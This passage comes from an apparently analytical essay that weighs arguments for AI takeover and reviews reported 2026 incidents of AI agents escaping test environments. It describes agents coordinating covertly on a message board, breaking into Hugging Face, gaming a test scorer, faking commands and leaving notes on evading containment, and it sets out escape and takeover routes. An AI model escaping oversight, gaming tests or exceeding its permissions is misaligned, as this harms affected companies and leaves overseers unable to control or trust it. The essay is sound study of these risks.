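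The term describes what an actor could do, whether or not it does it. It is also relative to what rivals can do. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. An AI could therefore improve enormously and gain no such advantage if its rivals improved just as much. The copies of a popular model might together do more work than all of humanity, but no single actor would hold that power if the copies worked for thousands of different owners.

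An AI could do terrible harm without a decisive strategic advantage, for example by wrecking the power grids that its own hardware relied on. But it would be unstoppable only if it stayed ahead of everyone trying to stop it. The first project to begin a takeoff has a head start, and Bostrom noted that past technology projects typically led their nearest competitors by a few months to a few years. Such a lead is decisive only if the AI's abilities grow a great deal in that time.

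### From a lead in time to a lead in ability

If two projects improve at the same rate and one is a fixed time behind, the leader's ability exceeds the follower's by a factor of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Ability doubles every | One month ahead | Three months ahead | Lead needed to be 10,000 times ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.06 times | 1.19 times | 13 years |
| Six months | 1.12 times | 1.41 times | 6.6 years |
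| Month | 2 times | 8 times | 13 months |
| Week | 20 times | 8,000 times | 13 weeks |

A three-month lead is hardly noticeable if ability doubles every year, but overwhelming if it doubles every week. The premise that the first AI would outrun its rivals therefore depends heavily on the premise that its ability would grow fast.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can handle. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so they lead by a factor of about 1.74. When an open-weight model can manage a one-hour task, the best closed model can manage one of about an hour and three quarters, which is too small a lead for anyone to dominate the world.

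In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling an invention than by keeping it.

Budgets have grown since then. Ten thousand times a billion dollars is $10 trillion. Anthropic was spending $40 billion a year on computing power in late 2026, and a company spending that much would need a 250-fold gain, or eight doublings, to reach $10 trillion. The escaped AI in the earlier middle case, with an income of $300 million, would need 15 doublings.

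One reader objected that an AI would not have to outproduce the world, because it could concentrate on a small part that mattered, such as the main armies, or steal what others made. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries, and that stealing on this scale requires being better at theft than everyone else is at preventing it. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to get away with robbing the world.

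### What escaping does to the lead

The first AI to escape might not be the most capable one. It might come from a company with poor security or be an open-weight model that somebody set loose. Even if it came from the leading company, that company would still have the same weights and far more chips to run them on, so the AI would start with no lead over its developer.

An escaped AI's lead over rival companies would start to shrink. Suppose a rival is three months behind, and the escaped AI, with about 1 per cent of the rival's chips, does research at a tenth of the rival's speed. The rival reaches the AI's starting level after three months. By then the AI has made only as much progress as the rival makes in about nine days, so the rival passes it after about 3.3 months. In general, the lead lasts for its original length divided by one minus the AI's speed as a fraction of the rival's.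 At a quarter of the rival's speed, the lead would last four months.

That calculation does not depend on the doubling time, so a fast takeoff would give the AI a larger lead when it escaped but would not make the lead last longer. An AI eight times ahead would have to use its lead within a few months.

This assumes that being ahead does not itself speed up research. If it did, the lead would last a little longer. An AI with 1 per cent as many chips as its rival, but eight times as much research from each chip, would have the equivalent of 8 per cent. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the AI would work at 28 per cent of the rival's speed and keep its lead for just over four months.

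The developer could also give up its own advantage by withdrawing the model, as OpenAI did after the July break-in. Withdrawing a model that has misbehaved is sensible, but after an escape the company would lose its best tool for matching the escaped copy.

### Would the gains spread or stay secret?

Hanson argues that a single project is unlikely to pull far ahead. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his argument that, to do so, a small team would have to find a very powerful set of design ideas before anyone else and keep them secret. Its AI would then have to become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world put together, including all the other AIs. Hanson finds this about as believable as the plot of a supervillain comic.

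He gives fifteen reasons for doubt, including that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in sixty years of research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. If progress consists of many small gains at many organisations, each organisation has most of what the others have.

Hanson's wording is stronger than the works he cites justify, as Muehlhauser agreed when a reader complained. His point about design is also weaker now, because the Transformer made a very large difference. But its inventors published it and every leading company could use it, so the gain spread. Companies now keep their best algorithms to themselves, which makes Hanson's conclusion less secure than it was in 2016.

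Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one side could win even if the takeoff were slow. He pointed out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when navies had iron-hulled steamships. He thought that several times since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as those thirty years.

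In Kokotajlo's model, a project can lead without inventing more than all its rivals combined. Every project can use all published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of each of the others. He thought secrets might last long enough for this lead to matter, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Weaker projects could pool their research against the leader, but he expected this to be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff at 30 per cent or more.

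The history of the atomic bomb is also evidence against his view. The United States had a four-year lead in the most powerful weapon yet built, and the largest economy, but it did not take over the world. Bostrom suggested that an AI would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, partly because people are cautious about gambles that could destroy them. The United States might also have failed if it had tried. One participant in the discussion of KatjaGrace's summary pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry.

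A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in his own argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and a rival finds 100 ideas a year, the rival is a year behind. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival finds 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put it only 36 days behind. To keep a one-year lead, the leader would now need 1,000 secret ideas. It could get that many only by making much of the new progress itself, which a leader that gets most of its ideas from published work cannot do.

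With the correction, his argument leads to nearly the opposite conclusion for a takeoff spread over many companies. Kokotajlo still thinks that one company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. That share is much more plausible for a leading laboratory than for an AI running on rented chips.

### How close the competitors were in late 2026

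Public models from the leading companies were very close in capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A month earlier, different models from the same two companies had shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was then level with Claude Fable 5.1, its closest approach to the top since February, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

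When one model does lead, the margin is small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, when Fable 5.1 had 164. At the 15 to 29 points a year that METR measured at Anthropic, a two-point lead is about four to seven weeks of progress.

The ranking also depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in mathematics but was three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on their set of professional tasks, which range from chip design to law, but did badly at software engineering. An escaped AI would need to be good at hacking, running servers and earning money, so the overall leader might not be the best able to survive.

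Open-weight models were about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights, and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

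Kokotajlo's correction implies that such gaps should shrink as progress speeds up. Raschka's figures support this only weakly, because the gap varies too much from one release to the next to show a clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and the first Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that the gap is about twice as large in hacking, the skill that matters most for an escape.

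All these comparisons use released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 for three months before releasing it, Kimi was really six months behind in early December. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders cannot tell how far apart those models are, so one company might have a large secret lead. An AI that escaped during training would be an unreleased model.

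### Attack and defence with AI on both sides

Even if its rivals were equally capable, an escaped AI could do well if attacking computers were much easier than defending them. AI has made it far easier to find flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

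Fixes have not kept up everywhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the total had a confirmed fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without the list showing it. Large companies can move much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

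Attackers benefit from incomplete repairs because they need only one way in. If a network's software has 100 serious flaws and the defenders fix 95, an attacker with a 20 per cent chance of finding each of the other five has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. The defenders would have to fix 99 to bring that down to 20 per cent.

Defenders have advantages too. They can read their own source code, search it with far more computing power and install fixes without hiding. They also usually get the best models first. Open-weight models may take about six months to find a flaw that a leading closed model finds today, which gives maintainers a rough deadline for fixing it. An AI that escaped from a leading company would remove that delay, because it would be as good at finding flaws as the defenders' best model from the first day.

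These figures make it likely that an escaped AI could keep breaking into some badly defended computers, which is what it would need to survive. They are much weaker evidence that it could defeat everyone, because it would then have to break into the best-defended computers, including those of armies and AI companies, and keep control of them. Attackers' advantages would also work against the escaped AI, since it would have to defend its own machines against governments and companies whose AI was just as good at breaking in.

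### Would rival AIs oppose it or join it?

Other AIs might be the best defence against an escaped one. In a 2007 talk transcribed by a participant in KatjaGrace's discussion, Omohundro proposed that people and many intelligent agents live under a kind of constitution. People would probably be too slow to monitor the AIs, but the AIs could monitor one another, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the rules.

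In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo suggests that powerful AI systems might instead join together to overturn the existing order, much as people do in a coup or revolution. A large number of rivals would then offer no protection, because they would become the escaped AI's allies.

An escaped AI is more likely to go unopposed if the other AIs are alike. Suppose that five AIs each have an 80 per cent chance of reporting or resisting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five fail to act is 0.03 per cent. If their training is so similar that they all make the same decision, the chance is 20 per cent. The OpenAI agents that failed to report one another in July 2026 were alike in this way, so their failure is weak evidence of how an Anthropic or Google model would respond to an escaped OpenAI one.

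AIs with different goals would have reasons both to fight and to bargain. An escaped AI that gathered chips and money would leave less for the others. But any AI that did not want its developer to change its goals would share that interest with the escaped one. At first, the escaped AI would have little to offer. A model already running on a million chips would gain hardly anything from an ally with 17,500, and it would risk a shutdown if its developer discovered the arrangement.

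If several uncontrolled AIs kept one another in check, none would have a decisive strategic advantage, but people could still be unable to correct any of them.

### From computers to physical power

To dominate the world, an AI would have to control things outside computers. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a superhuman AI would gain that control by building a microscopic factory from materials ordered by mail, and it would do so quickly enough that its rivals would have very little time to react.

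*Contra EY* objects that the AI could not get such a machine to work without years of trial and error. The Wright brothers took four years to build a successful aeroplane, and mass production took 23 more. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years to go from the laboratory to mass production. *Contra EY* grants that engineers sometimes work very quickly, as when Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But such projects relied on decades of earlier work, whereas nobody has built anything like Yudkowsky's factory. *Contra EY* predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without people in its supply chains.

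That number is probably too high. The historical delays include long periods when few people were working on the problem or paying for it. The essay counts forty years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but the American project that built the bomb took about three. An AI could also reason about each failed experiment much faster than a person and plan many experiments at once.

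The point about factories is stronger, because better thinking does not remove the physical steps. Even highly automated factories make particular products, and people have to adjust the machines and supply the materials before a factory can make something else. An existing chip factory takes about 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips, so an escaped AI with a three-month lead could lose it before its first order of chips arrived. A smarter AI could shorten the process, but often only by designing new machines, which somebody would have to build first.

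An AI could instead work through people who already have power. It could pay factory owners or outbid their other customers, though it would still have to wait for the goods. Kokotajlo points out that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines AIs taking over a company, which then takes over the American government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks rather than by fighting it. An AI would not need to invent any weapons if it could direct the ones governments already have.

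People often compare an AI takeover to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. A few hundred Spaniards defeated states with millions of people, but epidemics and large numbers of local rebels helped them. Kokotajlo thinks the rebels' help makes the comparison better, because an AI could find human allies too. A takeover might look like a war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and ending up in charge.

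This route needs no new technology, but it depends on people continuing to cooperate, and the other factions could have AI advisers that were nearly as good. Escaping might even make political influence harder to gain, because officials are more likely to trust a model their government bought from a well-known company than to trust an anonymous adviser on the internet. An AI seeking that influence would therefore have a good reason not to escape.

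## What happened when AI agents reached the internet in 2026

Chatbots that can search the web have been on the market since 2023. OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and many people now use models that also run code and act on websites. If connecting a capable model to the internet were enough to start a takeoff, one should have started by now.

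That is strong evidence about ordinary use. Suppose, for illustration, that people had run 10 billion sessions with web access and no model had run out of control. When something has never happened in n independent tries, a standard statistical rule puts its chance per try below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which here is three in 10 billion. The simplest version of the claim, that any general-purpose model that gets online will run out of control, is therefore wrong.

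The same record is much weaker evidence about the next model. A stronger system may behave differently from all the earlier ones, so it makes more sense to count models than sessions. If companies had released 50 major models with web access, then by the same rule the chance per model could still be almost 6 per cent. Most sessions were also short and ran on the company's hardware with its safeguards switched on. A model that is looking up train times usually can't reach its own weights, so it would have had little opportunity to escape even if escaping had served its goals. Permitted access is therefore a poor test of what an AI could do if it had escaped or had already become far more capable than people.

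In 2026, agents at several companies got onto the internet or into other people's systems without permission. These cases come closer to what the argument describes.

### From the first notes to the shutdown

The trouble at OpenAI began during training, when agents were given tasks they could not complete. On 8 May, an agent that needed files from the internet but had no connection tried and failed to get around the block. Four days later, another agent left a note on a shared internal service asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could exchange messages. By 26 May, some agents had internet access that the company had not intended, according to OpenAI's technical report.

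OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand how significant these were. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test run in which agents were using the message board, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

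The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, after exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI ran inside its research systems. By that evening they had a new message board. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and copied private data and source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models, according to The Record.

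OpenAI did not end the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that an outside process, which METR could not identify, ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

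OpenAI received an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its own systems. The next day, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face and took the first steps to contain it, including removing 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and running of the main model involved, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

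The alert came eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet. Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it needed about six days to stop the main model completely. The response was expensive, and by late August the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. But a company can accept a delayed training run, so the case does not meet the definition of an uncontrollable system.

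### A thousand agents trying to pass a test

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without some of its usual safeguards.

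The agents wanted a passing score on ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but believed that the automated scorer would reject them. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and it classified 97 as hoping to learn about the scorer or gain access to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack did nothing for the agents' scores.

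This is good evidence for one part of Omohundro and Bostrom's case. The agents tried to reach the internet and collect passwords because these were useful for something else, although nobody had given them either goal. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will try to survive. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the result. In one case, another agent allowed such an experiment only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer decided to go ahead.

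The agent that started the message board sent its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger remaining budget, and the newer agent then directed much of the work. A project could therefore outlast the agents that began it. This fits quite well with Bostrom's point that software may give more weight to its goals than to any one copy of itself. An AI trying to persist for months could hand over its work in the same way, although these agents did so only to cheat on a test.

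Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI found some that refused to take part, but METR reports that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined in. The few refusals gave little protection because the other agents continued the attack.

The conditions of the test made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI had set some impossible tasks, allowed some agents to work on them for days and left out the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. However, a company that ran a hundred times as many agents could still see about as many break-ins.

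The group also became more capable without any change to the model's weights. METR believes the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time. Agents shared tools, divided up the work and learned from experiments that had ended other agents' runs. This kind of growth is limited, because better teamwork does not produce a better model. Training is a more worrying source of growth. OpenAI found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, because training sometimes rewarded them.

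### Weights, computers and resistance to shutdown

OpenAI has published no evidence that the agents copied the model's weights out of the company. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) described copying as a bigger loss of control and noted that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control its access. The company had locked down the weights by 23 July and later moved them to restricted storage.

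However, OpenAI does not say in either of its August reports that it looked for stolen weights and found none. Lack of time would not have prevented a theft, because a connection of one gigabit per second could carry a file the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro 44 times in eleven and a half days. It is less clear whether the agents could have reached the weights. On 19 July, they had administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI does not say whether any of these would have let them reach a model's weights.

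The agents used computers that belonged to other people. They took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, and launched parts of the attack from there. They also stored files in a stranger's account at another company. In OpenAI's account, these machines ran scripts and passed on messages while the models stayed at OpenAI. Its report does not mention agents renting accelerators, running a model on stolen ones or obtaining money. The agents also stole cloud credentials from Hugging Face, which might have given them more computing power if they had looked for it.

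The evidence on shutdown is mixed. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports from Hugging Face's account that the agents moved the systems coordinating their attack from one online service to another to keep the attack running. After OpenAI rebuilt its shared service in early July, the agents took about two days to get back onto the internet. Both involved getting around defences, and an AI would need the same skills to avoid a shutdown.

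The agents METR quotes reacted mildly when Hugging Face cut them off. One decided to wait until the service recovered. Another posted on the message board that a stolen key no longer worked. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent trying to stop OpenAI's staff from ending its run. But METR's review covered events only up to 13 July, six days before the staff began shutting down the tests, so it can't show how the agents behaved during the shutdown.

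Three anonymous sources described behavior closer to resistance, telling Reuters that an OpenAI agent had left notes for future versions of itself on how to get free of the company's restrictions, according to NDTV. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* quotes the Reuters report as saying that, according to one of the three, monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. The notes may have been part of the message boards that OpenAI later described. The claim about monitoring would be more serious if true, but it comes from one person, and the wording doesn't make clear how the systems were disconnected.

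A lack of evidence may also mean that incidents went unnoticed or undisclosed. METR found faked commands in about 7 per cent of the agent records it reviewed. All the fakes it noticed were small tests, but more convincing ones would have been harder to notice. Booth reports that the new laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a company could legally keep a less dangerous escape secret.

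### Anthropic, Google, Meta and a second failure at OpenAI

There were similar incidents with Anthropic's models. In April, the company disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had got out of a closed test environment and emailed a researcher. Anthropic had told the model to try to escape, so the result showed that it could escape, not that it would try to without being told.

In four later incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. The models did not have to break out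 to reach the internet, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether a model can be contained and more about how recklessly one may pursue a task.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September. METR had documented dozens of other cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The problem was clearly not limited to one model or one company's training methods. But many of these cases happened in cybersecurity tests, where companies ask models to break into systems and often remove the safeguards that would stop them. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how often agents do this in ordinary work.

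OpenAI's containment failed again in September. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It had spent the previous two months urgently strengthening its defences, but this had not been enough to keep the model offline. The pause does show that a company can stop its most advanced work when it detects a problem.

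### The premises against the cases

The table compares the full argument's seven premises with what is publicly known. "None reported" means only that the public accounts used here describe no such event.

| Premise | Permitted web access | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic, Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Motive to escape | No general tendency visible | Partly supported: agents sought access in order to pass a test | Partly supported: Claude models pursued tasks recklessly |
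| 2. Gets out | Not tested, because companies allowed the access | Supported for the agents' actions; none reported for weights | Supported for actions, sometimes because of a faulty set-up |
| 3. Copies itself | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| 4. Computers and money | No independent supply reported | Partly supported: agents used other people's machines, but none reported for accelerators or money | No lasting supply reported |
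| 5. Fast growth in ability | No takeoff followed | Better teamwork, but no improvement in the model reported | None reported |
| 6. Nobody can shut it down | Companies can end sessions | Contradicted in this case: OpenAI stopped the model after it noticed | No lasting loss of control reported |
| 7. No rival can match it | Not tested | Contradicted in this case: Hugging Face locked the agents out | None reported |

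The evidence is strongest for the early steps. Agents can find a reason to leave a test environment, get out and break into a well-run company. The evidence is much weaker for the later steps, which require an AI to run on its own hardware. In laboratory tests, models have installed working copies of themselves when asked, but no public account shows an AI doing this outside the laboratory after an escape.

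The evidence against these two premises is limited. OpenAI could stop the model easily only because it was still running on OpenAI's machines. Hugging Face's success is a single case, and its defenders worked at a disadvantage. They had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, and the safety filters on leading AI models blocked some of the analysis, so they had to use an open-weight model on the company's own hardware. The agents worked without such restrictions.

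### How experts interpret the incidents

Some experts think the word "rogue" exaggerates what happened. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the AI was asked to do something and did it by cheating. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge made a similar point to Nolan and saw no sign that the models had tried to mislead their users.

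Both were right that the agents had no grand plan of their own, but METR's findings, published a month after Ó hÉigeartaigh's comments, show that this description is incomplete. The task instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and many agents knew they were breaking the rules. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help others. One noted that its group had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Although the agents were mainly trying to deceive the automated scorer, their methods could also have misled a human investigator.

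Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes, the software barriers around such tests, are "notoriously insecure". The system was never truly sealed, because its models could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit safety at nuclear plants, which often physically separate critical systems from the internet. The timeline supports Khlaaf's criticism of the security, because the agents got out through the same internal service in both May and July. OpenAI removed that service from the test environment only after the attack.

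Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried about the trend. If companies can't contain a model of this ability, Hobbhahn asked, what should people expect from much more powerful ones? OpenAI's second failure, in September, strengthens that concern, though it does not show that a physically isolated system would also have failed. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to fix the flaws that models use to escape, but that nobody can fix everything a creative AI might exploit. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

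Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, draws the most drastic conclusion. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), he calls the agents' attack a warning "to not make them smarter", which he says will probably require global cooperation. The incident alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because the agents gained nothing from it and OpenAI shut them down. His conclusion also depends on the argument that future systems will have more dangerous goals and be too capable to stop.

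Ajeya Cotra considers the attack far more serious than earlier incidents. To Cotra, it feels more than halfway from the simple cheating known six months before to a full AI takeover, a judgement that relies on the attack's route through the AI company itself. "More than halfway" is an impression of how much AI behaviour has changed. It does not mean that the remaining steps are equally easy or that a takeover has a 50 per cent chance.

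John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that the skills that let models attack computers also help people defend them, and that OpenAI benefits when investors hear that its models are dangerously powerful. That interest is a good reason to want outside evidence, and there is a fair amount of it. Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew who was responsible, and METR reviewed about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report, which makes it harder for others to judge how much the instructions contributed to the attack.

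These experts mostly agree on what happened, but disagree about whether containment can improve as fast as models do and whether it addresses the main danger. Complete physical isolation would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, as Khlaaf's argument implies. It would do much less against Cotra's scenario, in which the agents never need to leave the company. A company also can't isolate a model that it wants to sell as an agent with internet access, so Hobbhahn's question would remain even if every test environment were secure.
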